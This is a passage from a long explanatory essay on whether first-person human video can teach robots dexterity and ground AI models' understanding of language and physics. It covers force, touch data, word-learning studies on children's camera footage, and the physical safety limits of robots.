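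A 60-gram egg weighs about 0.6 newtons. Two fingers can hold it only if 2μN ≥ mg, where N is the force each finger applies, μ the friction coefficient and mg the weight. If the shell is dry and μ is 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 0.6 newtons. If the shell is wet and μ drops to 0.2, the minimum is 1.5 newtons. Neither force bends the shell enough for a head camera to see, so the two grips look the same.

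The speed of the response to slip also matters. In the 1980s, Roland Johansson and Gordon Westling found that people tighten their grip roughly 70 milliseconds after an object starts to slip. Even an egg in free fall would drop only 2.4 cm in that time. When GR00T 2 Turbo runs on a humanoid, it plans a new block of movements about once a second, according to *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей*. An egg dropped from a kitchen counter hits the floor in less than half a second, so a robot like this would need a faster controller that can detect slip.

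### How a position label loses the force

Force is also missing from the action labels. A teleoperation log contains the operator's command as well as the position the robot reached, and the difference between the two often reveals the force. Many robot grippers behave roughly like a spring:

F = k(w − w_c)

Here w is the actual distance between the fingers, w_c is the commanded distance and k is the stiffness. If the egg is 45 mm wide, the operator commands 44 mm and k is 2 newtons per millimetre, the fingers stop at the shell and press with 2 newtons. A policy that learns the command will press about as hard.

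Human video contains no commands, so in the EgoDex pretraining of GR00T N1.6 that *PointWAM* reports, the label is the hand's next position. When a person lifts a 45 mm wide egg from a box, that position has the fingers 45 mm apart. A robot that copied it exactly would touch the shell without pressing, and the egg would stay in the box. Robot demonstrations in post-training can correct this, but only for the kinds of object they include.

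### Brooks's argument about dexterity

In September 2025 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies such as Figure and Tesla were collecting the wrong data. He says that when speech recognition, image labelling and language models succeeded by learning from large datasets, engineers had first processed the raw signal in ways that suited human hearing, sight or language. They could do so because people had long known how to record and transmit sound, images and words. Nobody has a comparable way to record and replay touch.

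Second, Brooks argues that human dexterity depends on touch. He cites an estimate of about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of a hand, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. He also describes two videos from Johansson's laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. She could still feel forces through her muscles, so a robot with only cameras has even less information than she had.

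Brooks also thinks that developers are training models to learn the wrong thing. A policy goes from what the robot senses now to what it does now, whereas people seem to follow a plan that touch adjusts along the way. He concludes that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. (His own company builds warehouse robots on wheels, and investors have asked him why it doesn't build humanoids.)

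The first step of the argument is the weakest, because three cases in which preprocessing helped don't show that touch needs the same treatment, or that a robot has to handle objects the way people do. Soft fingers, for example, can hold an egg without measuring anything, because they spread the force. The second step has much better support, but it concerns human hands. Experiments are needed to find out how much a robot can do without touch.

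Some later results are evidence against his view. Infobae reports that robots running GR00T 2, which receives no direct touch data, lit matches. In a chemistry test described by 易, a robot succeeded 65% of the time at placing filter paper in a funnel and wetting it. Wet paper tears easily, so this task is more delicate than picking up a block. The robot learned the procedure from human demonstrations, with no teleoperation of that task, but it still needed general movement data for its own body.

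But the woman with numb fingertips also lit her match. Brooks's evidence implies that a robot without touch will be slow and clumsy, and a single success doesn't refute that. A fair test would compare how long the robot takes and how often it fails, but Infobae gives neither for the matches.

Brooks also points to fifteen challenges for humanoids set by his colleague Benjie Holson, such as hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics*, published by Physical Intelligence in December 2025, reports that the company's robots completed several of them with simple grippers. This result counts against Brooks's view of what robots can do without a rich sense of touch. The robots learned these tasks from robot demonstrations, so the result is not evidence for training on human video.

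The best tests of his argument would be tasks in which the important contact is hidden and a small error in force ruins the result, such as tightening a plastic thread without stripping it. GR00T 2 sometimes misses half-turned screws, which is the kind of failure he would expect. His forecast about profitable humanoids can't be tested yet.

### Goldberg's 100,000 years

A month before Brooks's essay, the roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) compared the amount of training data available for robots and vision-language models in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model, while the largest robot dataset he knew of contained about one year of recordings. At that pace, he wrote, it would take 100,000 years to get a general-purpose robot trained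 on as much data as ChatGPT.

Counting a year as 8,766 hours puts later datasets on the same scale.

| Data | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Text and images for a large model, in Goldberg's estimate | about 877 million | 100,000 |
| YouTube, in Goldberg's estimate | about 307 million | 35,000 |
| Human video for DYNA-2 | over 1 million | over 114 |
| Human video for GR00T 2 | 402,730 | 46 |
| Teleoperation for GR00T 2 | 23,500 | 2.7 |

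Teleoperation data has grown less than threefold since his estimate, so he was right that collecting it is slow. Video has grown much faster. Micro1 says that it alone collects 160,000 hours a month, or about 220 years of video per year. At that rate, it would need more than 450 years to reach 100,000 years of video.

The estimate is weak evidence of when useful robots will arrive, because it assumes that a robot needs as many years of data as a language model, which nobody has shown. GR00T 2 completed 40% of attempts at 50 selected tasks without demonstrations on the target robot, after training on about 50 years of data of all kinds. Years are also a poor unit for comparing text with movement, since an hour of reading and an hour of sewing contain very different amounts of information.

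Goldberg had considered video and thought it unpromising because software can't recover finger and object movements precisely enough. Hand tracking is still inaccurate, but policies improved anyway, which suggests that pretraining needs less precision than he assumed. His point holds up better for the last stage of a task, where, as he notes, an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. In the interview *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), he still describes a massive shortage of real interaction data, especially for manipulation.

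### What a model can't learn by watching

Even video with perfect force readings would show only what people chose to do. If a cook always grips an egg with about one newton, her recordings don't show what happens at half a newton or at 50, which a robot needs to know when it is about to use the wrong force.

People also choose their actions for reasons that video doesn't record, and this can make a good action look bad. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 clips of warehouse workers carrying sealed boxes that look identical, but half of them are heavy. The workers feel the weight as they start to lift, and usually carry the heavy ones with both hands.

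| | Dropped when carried with two hands | Dropped when carried with one hand |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy boxes | 45 of 450 (10%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Light boxes | 0 of 50 | 0 of 450 |
| All boxes, as the camera sees them | 45 of 500 (9%) | 15 of 500 (3%) |

Suppose that using two hands cuts the risk of dropping a heavy box to a third but makes no difference for a light one. Heavy and light boxes look the same on video, and people mostly use two hands for the heavy ones, so the two-handed carries in the clips end in drops three times as often. A world model trained on these clips would predict a 3% chance of dropping a box with one hand and 9% with two, so a planner would choose one hand every time. The robot would then drop 15% of its boxes, compared with 5% if it always used two hands.

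A model trained on a million clips with the same proportions would make the same mistake with more confidence. Adding a weight sensor would fix this, and so would having the robot choose at random whether to carry each box with one hand or two, because the number of hands would no longer depend on the weight.

Policies that copy actions have a related problem, which de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine named in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). In their example, a car's dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A model that sees the dashboard can predict braking almost perfectly from the light without learning anything about pedestrians. When the model drives, it never brakes, because the light it relies on comes on only after braking.

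They tested this on video games by writing the player's previous move onto the screen. The extra information made the player's next move easier to predict, but the policies that received it played worse. To find out which inputs mattered, the researchers let candidate policies play or asked an expert what to do. Neither method is possible with only a fixed collection of recordings.

A robot policy could take the same shortcut if it received the hand's previous movement as an input. Suppose a worker's hands start a new movement every two seconds. At 30 frames a second, a policy that repeats the last movement is right in 59 of 60 frames, or 98% of the time, but a robot using it would never start moving from rest. The shortcut is less accurate when the policy has to predict a whole second of movement at once, because about half of those predictions would include a change.

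Videos of skilled workers also contain few examples of recovering from a bad grip, because skilled workers rarely need to. If a robot has a 1% chance of going wrong at each of 100 steps and can't recover, it finishes the task 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If it can recover from four out of five errors, it finishes 82% of the time. Robots also make different errors from people. Zhang Li may occasionally have to straighten a crooked seam, but her video won't show how to free a robot finger caught in the cloth.

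### Recording touch

The most direct remedy is to measure touch while people work. Buyers are asking for gloves and other sensors, according to The Business Times, and Agarwal says that touch and motion sensors can show how much force a worker used or whether an object slipped. Albert Causo of Hand Plus Robotics thinks that switching between sight and touch matters most, and capturing this requires recording both at the same time.

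First-person video paired with touch readings is still scarce. *OpenTouch* (2025), a dataset of people using their hands in everyday places, contains 5.1 hours of it, with readings from the whole hand. GR00T 2 was trained on almost 80,000 times as much human video.

Deform360, a newer dataset from Brown, Columbia and MIT, records touch-sensing grippers handling soft objects. *LeRobot v0.6.0 Adds World Models, Reward Models, and an Open GR00T*, by topicqueue, reports that it contains 1,980 interactions with 198 everyday objects and more than 215 hours of footage from 41 surrounding cameras. If that total counts each camera's footage separately, the interactions last only about five hours altogether, or an average of about ten seconds each. Otherwise, they average about six and a half minutes.

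There is some evidence that touch helps. *3D-ViTac* (Huang, Wang et al., 2024) added dense touch sensors to a robot's fingers and found that its policies did much better than camera-only ones, especially with fragile objects such as eggs. The policies were trained on robot demonstrations, so the touch readings came from the same fingers in training and in use. Sensors in a glove worn by a person sit in different places and respond differently from a robot's, which adds a second embodiment gap to the visual one.

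Hardware is becoming less of an obstacle, at least in laboratories. NVIDIA's reference humanoid for university research has two five-fingered hands with touch sensors, according to *Nvidia unveils open humanoid robot for university research* (Mitchell, 2026). But developers can't pretrain a model to use those sensors on ordinary head-camera video, because that video contains no touch readings.

A small touch dataset might still help a lot if video supplies the rest. EgoScale needed only 54 hours of matched recordings to connect human movement to a robot. A few dozen hours recorded with gloves might do the same for force, though this is only a guess for now.

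### Practice on the robot

With *reinforcement learning*, a robot tries a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what worked better than usual. Suppose it gets one point each time it inserts a plug, and it succeeds in 10 of 50 tries when pushing gently and 40 of 50 when pushing firmly. The average score is 0.5 overall, 0.2 for gentle pushes and 0.8 for firm ones, so training makes firm pushes more common.

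The robot has learned something about force without a touch sensor, because it knows its own commands and sees how each attempt ends. It has also compared two actions in the same situation, which it couldn't do from the video of the warehouse workers. It still can't feel when a particular plug jams, so practice with touch sensors should work better than practice without them.

Video pretraining makes this practice feasible by raising the robot's initial success rate. A robot that succeeds in 1% of attempts needs 100 attempts on average to succeed once, which takes 50 minutes if each lasts 30 seconds. At 40%, the average success rate of GR00T 2 without demonstrations, it needs two or three. But on the ten tasks that GR00T 2 never completed, a score based only on success would have given it nothing to learn from.

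NVIDIA reports that GR00T 2 with reinforcement learning achieved success rates of 88% to 96% on three insertion tasks. Insertion is a good test because the last few millimetres depend on contact that the plug hides from the camera. At those rates, a factory that inserts 1,000 parts in a shift would have 40 to 120 failures.

The amount of robot time can be modest. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports near-perfect success on a range of tasks, including precise assembly, after 1 to 2.5 hours of practice on each. Success rates were on average twice those of policies trained only by imitation. Those hours also required human work, because a person supplied demonstrations and stepped in to correct the robot. At that rate, 1,000 tasks would take 1,000 to 2,500 robot hours, far less than the 23,500 hours of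 teleoperation behind GR00T 2. The robot would learn those 1,000 tasks, but it might not be able to do a new one.

Goldberg proposes collecting experience from robots that already do paid work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. That is about seven seconds per package, so the data are repetitive, much like factory video. But they include the robots' own mistakes, because the machines drop a package a few times an hour. He would first combine learned models with conventional engineering to make robots reliable enough for paid work.

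Simulation lets robots practice far more without breaking anything. Goldberg considers it unreliable for manipulation because tiny errors in friction or shape change the outcome, while Docca writes that researchers now use it to teach robots to align gears and connect cables. NVIDIA tested 14 versions of a robot policy on 25 tasks, both in simulated copies of real scenes and on real arms, and the simulated and real success rates correlated at 0.92. The correlation would be just as high if every policy did 20 points worse on the real arm, so it doesn't show that the simulated forces are accurate.

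## Whether first-person experience grounds language and general understanding

The grounding claim is more about understanding than skill. If it is right, video of someone pouring tea should help a model understand what "pour" means, even if the model never controls an arm.

### The argument step by step

The usual starting point is a 1990 paper by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. It describes someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every entry leads to more Chinese characters, and the learner never finds out which of them refers to a horse. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) explains that Harnad used this example to argue that the symbols in a computer program have no meaning of their own. He argued that people supply the meaning when they read the output, which makes it "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", a phrase quoted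 in *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024).

The argument for egocentric video adds to this:

1. Symbols defined only by other symbols don't refer to anything.
2. Perception and action connect symbols to things.
3. First-person video records what people perceive and what they do.
4. A model trained on it should therefore gain an understanding that text can't provide.

Harnad was writing about programs that follow explicit rules for combining symbols. A language model instead learns from text written by people who have seen horses, and the patterns in that text carry some information about horses. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that symbols may get their meaning from other symbols, while *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) calls the symbol grounding problem ill-posed. Many current models also train on captioned images, which connect the word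 "horse" to pictures of horses. For these models, the argument works only if first-person video adds something that captioned images lack.

Harnad thought that perception had to ground only a basic set of words. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a description. If he was right, a model might need first-person experience only for those basic words and could learn the rest from text.

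The evidence that people depend on action for word meaning is also incomplete. *Consensus Paper*, a review of embodied language learning, says sensory and motor experience can anchor a child's representation of a word. But researchers have either not found these effects in younger children or not looked for them.

### Watching an action and performing it

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that a recorded action is equivalent to acting. A child who pushes a cup off a table can push harder next time, but a model trained on the recording can't. The video also lacks touch and muscle memory, which *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts as part of what grounds a word such as "chair".

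In a 1963 experiment by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein, one kitten walked around a carousel and pulled a second kitten in a small gondola, so both saw much the same thing. Afterwards, the kitten that had walked put out its paws when lowered towards a surface and avoided an apparent drop, but the passenger did neither. Seeing the results of another animal's movement was evidently a poor replacement for moving, at least for learning to guide one's own body by sight. Learning what a word refers to might not require moving oneself.

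Studies of children give mixed evidence on whether hearing speech is enough to learn language. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* cites research on hearing children of deaf parents to argue that "mere exposure" to speech is not enough. In *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, Foushee and Srinivasan (2024) tested Tseltal infants, whom adults seldom address directly. The infants knew common nouns and greetings, and they could have learned the greetings only by overhearing them, so children may not need direct conversation to learn some early words. But these infants could still look around, reach for things and watch how people responded, none of which a model can do with a recording.

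### What models learn from a child's camera

Footage from cameras on small children's heads allows a more direct test, because it contains part of what a child saw and heard while learning to talk. One collection, SAYCam, has 472 hours from three children aged 6 to 32 months.

In a study published in 2024, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained vision models on about 200 hours of first-person video from one child, with no labels or language. On average, the models did about 70% as well as a strong model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A general learning method can therefore learn useful visual categories from video of one child's surroundings. The study didn't test whether the models could connect those categories to words.

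Vong, Wang, Orhan and Lake added words in a 2024 *Science* paper, *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*. They used 61 hours of video, less than six days of a child's waking life, with transcripts of what people said. Their model converts each frame and each utterance into a list of numbers and calculates a similarity s between them. Training raises the similarity between an utterance and the frame that goes with it, and lowers it for other frames. In simplified form, with one correct frame and three others, the training error is

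L = −ln[e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + e^(s₃) + e^(s₄))]

If all four similarities are equal, L is about 1.39. If s₁ is 2 and the others are 0, L falls to 0.34. A child may hear "ball" when both a ball and a chair are in view, but over many such moments the ball is in view more consistently than the chair. Psychologists call learning from this pattern *cross-situational learning*.

The researchers tested the model by giving it a word and four pictures and having it choose the picture that matched. It was right 61.6% of the time with frames from the same child's video and 34.7% with photographs of unfamiliar examples. Choosing at random would give 25%. If the model has learned some words perfectly and chooses at random for the rest, those scores correspond to having learned about 49% and 13% of the words.

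This shows that a model can learn to connect some nouns with objects from a small sample of one child's experience, without built-in rules of language. But the transcripts had already divided the speech into words, which a child has to do for herself. The test also did not cover most of language, including how words combine into sentences.

*On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025) repeated the study with all three children, using automatic transcription to obtain seven times as much data. The basic result held, though accuracy varied between children's datasets.

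#### A larger test with 48 children

In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) used 2,441 hours of video from BabyView, a newer collection. They kept the vision system fixed while the model learned to connect words with images, which let them compare a system trained on about 1.7 billion internet images with others trained only on the children's video.

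The model chose the right picture for 81.6% of common objects when it used the internet-trained vision system. When it used the systems trained on children's video, it did better than chance but far worse. Both kinds of vision system could sort the test photographs into categories almost perfectly, but they differed in how well they supported word learning from the cluttered scenes in the children's video. The 81.6% result is therefore evidence that children's experience contains enough information to connect many nouns with objects, but only for a model that already has good vision.

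A Gemini model judged that only 10% of the utterances the children heard referred to something visible in the matching frame, though a check against human ratings suggests the true figure is about 16%. Training on that 10% alone raised the score to 88.8%. At the dataset's average of 697 utterances an hour, this means about 170,000 selected pairs produced a higher score than the full 1.7 million.

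Children also start behind the best model but then improve much faster. The footage amounts to about seven months of waking life, if a child is awake for 4,000 hours a year. One-year-olds have had more experience than that, yet they recognise few of the test words. On a harder vocabulary test for ages 5 to 12, the best model scored only 48%, partly because many of the words never occurred in its training data. Frank and colleagues suggest that memory, attention and social understanding may all help children speed up.

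They also trained a text-only model on the same transcripts. Its estimates of how closely two nouns are related had a correlation of 0.45 with adults' judgements, compared with 0.31 for the model that used images. Images still added some information that the text lacked. But even for a small child's vocabulary, text provided more of this kind of knowledge than the argument from ungrounded symbols might lead us to expect. (Knowing that "cup" and "spoon" are related is not the same as being able to pick out a cup.)

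### Egocentric video and captioned images

*EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) compared egocentric video with other training data, using datasets of roughly equal size. Both the vision and the language parts of each model were trained on the dataset being tested, so no knowledge from the internet could carry over. One design learned to match pictures with words, and another to generate captions. The test covered nouns, adjectives and grammar, and random guessing would score 50%.

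The match between words and pictures in each dataset was measured by comparing the similarity scores of real pairs with those of shuffled pairs. A value of 0 means the scores don't distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones, and 1 means the scores separate them completely.

| Training data | Match between words and pictures | Matching model | Caption model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView, children's cameras | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
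| Ego4D, adults' cameras | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional web video | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned images | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

Models trained on the two egocentric datasets showed almost no measurable understanding of language. To test whether poorly matched speech and images were the reason, Lin and colleagues shuffled captions among the captioned images. The matching model's score fell from 66.5% to 61.2% with three quarters of the captions shuffled, and to 48.8% with all of them shuffled. BabyView's score falls between those last two, as expected if only 10 to 16% of its utterances fit the picture. Mismatched speech could explain most of the difference in scores, though the images differ in other ways too.

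People rarely describe what they are doing while they do it, which is a serious problem for the idea that raw first-person experience grounds language by itself. Someone washing a cup may be talking about dinner. *Objects Before Words* (Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model that follows objects through the moments around an utterance, then identifies which of them the words refer to. Children also get help from a speaker's gaze and pointing, which current training methods mostly ignore.

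Robot developers usually avoid the problem by having people or software caption each clip. The captions match what the clip shows, but the annotator has then supplied the connection between word and object. If training on captioned first-person video improves a model, that shows the video and captions are useful together, but it doesn't show that the experience alone supplied the meaning.

### Physical understanding without words

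A model might still learn from video how objects behave, as *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) claims for video in general. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) tested whether video from a child's point of view would help. They used IntPhys2, a test with pairs of clips in which one clip shows something physically impossible, such as an object that ceases to exist. A model passes if its average prediction error is higher for the impossible clip.

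| Model or group | Training video | Score |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's cameras | 50% |
| VideoMAE, another video model | Children's cameras | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of web tutorials | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1.73 million hours from mixed sources | 52% |
| People | None | 96% |

Guessing would give 50%. Neither the child's viewpoint nor a dataset more than 3,600 times as large made a clear difference. Su and colleagues suggest that the models may be missing information about the children's own movements, but they didn't test this by training a model on movement data. They also point out that average prediction errors are noisy, so the models may have learned more than their scores show.

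Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, got much better results from similar footage with a different method. Their model is given one complete frame and a tenth of another from a fraction of a second later, and it has to fill in the rest. The visible patches show how things have moved but not what everything looks like, so the model has to combine appearance from the first frame with motion from the second.

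Once the model is trained, the researchers can shift one patch of a cup in its input and see which other parts of the predicted image move with that patch. Those parts belong to the same object. The model learned this from video, without acting on anything.

After training on 868 hours of BabyView, the model could judge which of two points was further away with over 90% accuracy from a pair of images taken at slightly different positions. On a test of short interactions between a hand and one or two objects, it scored close to 100% on most interaction types. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well on most tasks. A model trained with V-JEPA 2's method on the same children's footage did much worse on the interaction test. The training method therefore accounts for part of the limit on what models learn from such video.

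But the interaction test is much easier than IntPhys2. It covers less than half a second, shows the model where the hand ends up, and counts a prediction as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than the starting frame is. A model can pass by learning that objects move with the hand. The test doesn't cover whether a hidden object still exists or whether a heavy one is harder to push. So the two studies are compatible. Children's video can teach a model about immediate motion, but neither study shows that it teaches the broader physical understanding that infants have.

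### General models trained on egocentric video

For a company building a general AI model, the practical test is whether adding egocentric video improves a model that already knows a lot. PhysBrain, which comes from a series of papers on "physical intelligence", is the most direct attempt. *PhysBrain 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes how software converts first-person clips into questions and answers, for example about which object is closer or what the person will do next. Training on these raised the scores of Qwen3-VL, a general model with 8 billion parameters:

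| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ERQA, reasoning about robot tasks | 43.0 | 45.5 |
| PhysBench, physical understanding | 48.5 | 50.2 |
| MMMU, academic questions with images | 53.2 | 55.2 |

ERQA has 400 questions, so the gain there is about ten more correct answers. The similar gain on MMMU, which has little to do with handling objects, suggests that something besides physical experience contributed. GPT-5, Gemini and larger Qwen models wrote the training questions and answers, and PhysBrain may have improved by learning from those models. The training mixture also included general image data. A fair control would use the same models to write the same number of questions about ordinary web video.

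*PhysBrain 1.5* (2026), from the DeepCybo team, reports a much larger gain. Its average over 28 tests of spatial understanding, planning and similar skills rose from 59.5 to 72.5, and it beat the original Qwen model on every test. The first training stage used about 30,000 hours of human video. A second stage added robot data, simulation data and 6.6 million examples of spatial and planning questions from many public datasets.

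Some of those datasets belong to the same projects as the tests. For example, the training data include MindCube-Train, EgoPlan-IT and VLABench:

| Test | Qwen3-VL | PhysBrain 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MindCube, imagining a scene from another viewpoint | 33.9 | 86.2 |
| EgoPlan-Bench2, planning the next action | 32.1 | 62.1 |
| VLABench, planning robot tasks | 44.8 | 76.4 |

These three tests account for nearly a third of the total gain across all 28. The team filtered its data for duplicates, so the model may not have seen the test questions, but it had trained on very similar ones. Comparing the finished model with the original can't show how much the human video contributed. To measure that, the team would have to run the second stage on a model that hadn't gone through the first.

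PhysBrain 1.5 improved on five general image and video tests and got worse on seven, mostly by small amounts. It got worse on both general video tests, despite the extra video. This doesn't look like a broad improvement in understanding, but it does show that a model can gain specialised physical skills without losing much else.

None of those twelve tests measures language without images, but Lin and colleagues measured it in their smaller models. After joint training on children's video and speech, the text part of the caption model fell from 58.8% to 54.6% on language tests where guessing gives 50%, losing almost half of its advantage over guessing. It lost about the same share with Ego4D and with captioned images, so the loss seems to come from the joint training more than from egocentric video. Their matching model also kept training on text alone during joint training, and it lost only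 one or two points on the egocentric datasets. A developer could probably limit the loss in a larger model the same way.

### Whether it is necessary, sufficient or useful

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has made one of the best-known arguments that text is not enough. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argued that machines need world models learned largely by observation. He has also estimated that a four-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 10¹⁵ bytes (20 megabytes a second over about 16,000 waking hours), roughly 50 times the text used to train a large language model.

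The comparison shows that text is a small part of human experience, but it doesn't show that a model needs the rest. V-JEPA 2, which follows LeCun's approach, trained on about 108 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake, yet it scored near chance on IntPhys2. The volume of visual data therefore can't fully explain what children understand.

David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI systems will need to learn mainly from their own interaction with an environment, because data from people will not take them far enough. Egocentric video is still data from people, since Zhang Li's headlamp records her experience of sewing rather than the model's. The argument therefore supports practice on a robot more than buying video. The environment need not be physical, though. One of their examples is AlphaProof, which practised by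 attempting mathematical proofs.

There is also good reason to doubt that first-person vision is necessary. In *Language and Experience* (1985), Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a girl, blind from early infancy, who learned language and used "look" to mean exploring with her hands. She had touch and movement, so her case shows that people can learn language without sight, but not that they can learn it without a body.

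In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind that had no bodies each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That is hard to reconcile with the view that all advanced reasoning depends on physical experience. But mathematical symbols get much of their meaning from formal rules, so success with them is weak evidence that a model can understand words such as "pour" without such experience.

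The tests in *PhysBrain 1.5* are more relevant because they concern physical scenes. GPT-6 Astra averaged 73.3 and Gemini 3.6 Flash 73.0, slightly above PhysBrain's 72.5, although the team ran both general models with little reasoning. General models can evidently reach this level without a robot body of their own.

However, these models aren't text-only, and outsiders don't know what video they trained on. Memories.ai told Shao that three of the top five frontier AI laboratories buy from it, but wouldn't name them. The company has an interest in making that claim, and a customer might use the footage only for robotics research. Still, outsiders can't assume that a frontier model has seen no egocentric video. The success of these models therefore can't show whether such video is necessary for physical understanding, though the video is clearly not necessary for everything we would call general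 ability.

With current methods, egocentric video alone is not enough to ground language, let alone produce general understanding. The best word-learning result from cameras worn by children relied on vision trained on internet images, and PhysBrain started from a model already trained on language. Without that kind of prior training, Lin and colleagues' models barely learned any language.

There is a better case that first-person video is useful, particularly for models that have to interpret first-person scenes. In WearVQA, a test cited by Lin and colleagues, existing models correctly answered only 24 to 52% of questions about images from wearable devices. Training on similar footage is an obvious way to improve these scores. It may also help with planning and spatial questions, as PhysBrain's results suggest, but other kinds of data might help just as much.

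Ego-Exo4D, one of PhysBrain's sources, would allow a cleaner test because it shows the same activities from the camera wearer's viewpoint and from outside. A developer could train one copy of a general model on each view, with the same captions and number of hours. If the copy trained on the wearer's view did better on new questions about physical events, that would be evidence that the first-person viewpoint itself helps.

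## Physical safety and misuse of robots trained on human video

A cook may steady an onion with her fingertips a centimetre from the knife, or flick a hot lid off a pan with her bare hand. She rarely gets hurt because she feels the heat or the blade and pulls away in time. A policy trained on video of her learns the same movements, but the robot can't feel or react as she does, and it may hurt someone standing next to it.

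### From a recorded habit to a scald

Suppose a man wearing a head camera pours tea into a mug his wife is holding, as he has done for years without an accident. The clip is a good demonstration for training purposes. It passes the filters because his hands are visible and the action has a clear end, and software captions it "pour hot tea into the mug".

Suppose a robot trained on first-person videos of people pouring tea is filling a mug that a woman is holding. The mug is 8 cm wide and the robot aims at the middle, so the stream has 4 cm to spare on each side. She turns to look at her phone, moving the mug sideways at 10 cm a second. A person pouring would stop within about a quarter of a second, after the mug had moved 2.5 cm. If the robot plans new movements only once a second, as GR00T 2 Turbo does on a humanoid, the stream can miss the mug after 0.4 seconds and keep flowing for another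 0.6. At 50 millilitres a second, that would spill 30 millilitres of nearly boiling tea on her hand.

Label errors make this worse. If the robot learned to pour 2 cm off centre because of poor hand tracking, the stream may miss after 0.2 seconds, increasing the spill to 40 millilitres.

The video also contains no force limits. Kelkar (2025), a partner at McKinsey, notes the same gap in data on workers who tighten screws. The man may rest the spout on the rim and ease off when he feels it touch. If the robot's target is 1 cm too low and its arm yields 1 mm for each newton of force, it presses on the rim with 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water.

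Nothing built into the policy stops it from acting when a scene is unfamiliar. Flow matching turns random noise into a smooth movement whether the camera shows an ordinary mug or a feeding cup that was absent from the training data. A developer could generate several movements for the same scene and stop the robot if they differ widely. This check could stop the robot needlessly when there are several good ways to pour, and it would miss a mistake that the policy makes every time.

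If most people pour into a mug that someone is holding, more video only reinforces the habit.

### Limits on speed, force and distance

The oldest protection for people near robots doesn't depend on what the policy has learned. A separate controller limits the arm's speed and force, and stops it when somebody comes too close. In simplified form, engineers calculate the minimum distance as

S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + b + c

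where v_h is the person's walking speed, v_r the robot's speed, t_r the time the system needs to react, t_s the time the robot needs to stop, b its braking distance and c a margin for measurement errors. Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres a second and the arm moves at 0.5. If the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the arm stops in another 0.3 over 7.5 cm, and the margin is 10 cm, the distance comes to about 87 cm.

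A robot that stays 87 cm away from people can't pour tea into a mug someone is holding. For work at close range, engineers instead limit how hard the robot can press on a person. But a robot arm pouring tea could stay within every such limit, moving slowly and never touching anyone, and still scald someone.

Stopping can be dangerous too. An arm that freezes halfway through pouring leaves the kettle tilted, and a humanoid that loses power may fall over. Mint's *All alone with a robot* describes a humanoid that lost its remote connection at the World Robot Conference 2026 in Beijing, collapsed and kept jerking on the floor until staff pinned it down to switch it off.

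AI models can help detect people, but they don't replace the conventional controller. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2, the reasoning model in Google DeepMind's robot system, halts the robot when a person is close and lets it resume only when the space is clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that such stopping is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Good average detection isn't enough for a safety rating, which requires evidence that the function rarely fails and that a fault in it leaves the machine in a safe state.

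### Judging whether an instruction is dangerous

The other layer is *semantic safety*, which means judging whether an act is dangerous in its context. Pouring tea into a mug that a toddler is holding is dangerous, even though the arm movements may be nearly identical to those for safely filling a mug on a table. DeepMind combines the two layers, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025).

DeepMind tests semantic safety with a series of benchmarks called ASIMOV. The original version, in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), gives a model an instruction and a description of a situation, sometimes with an image. The model judges whether following the instruction would be desirable, and is scored on how well it agrees with people. DeepMind also tested whether a "constitution", a written set of rules, improved the agreement.

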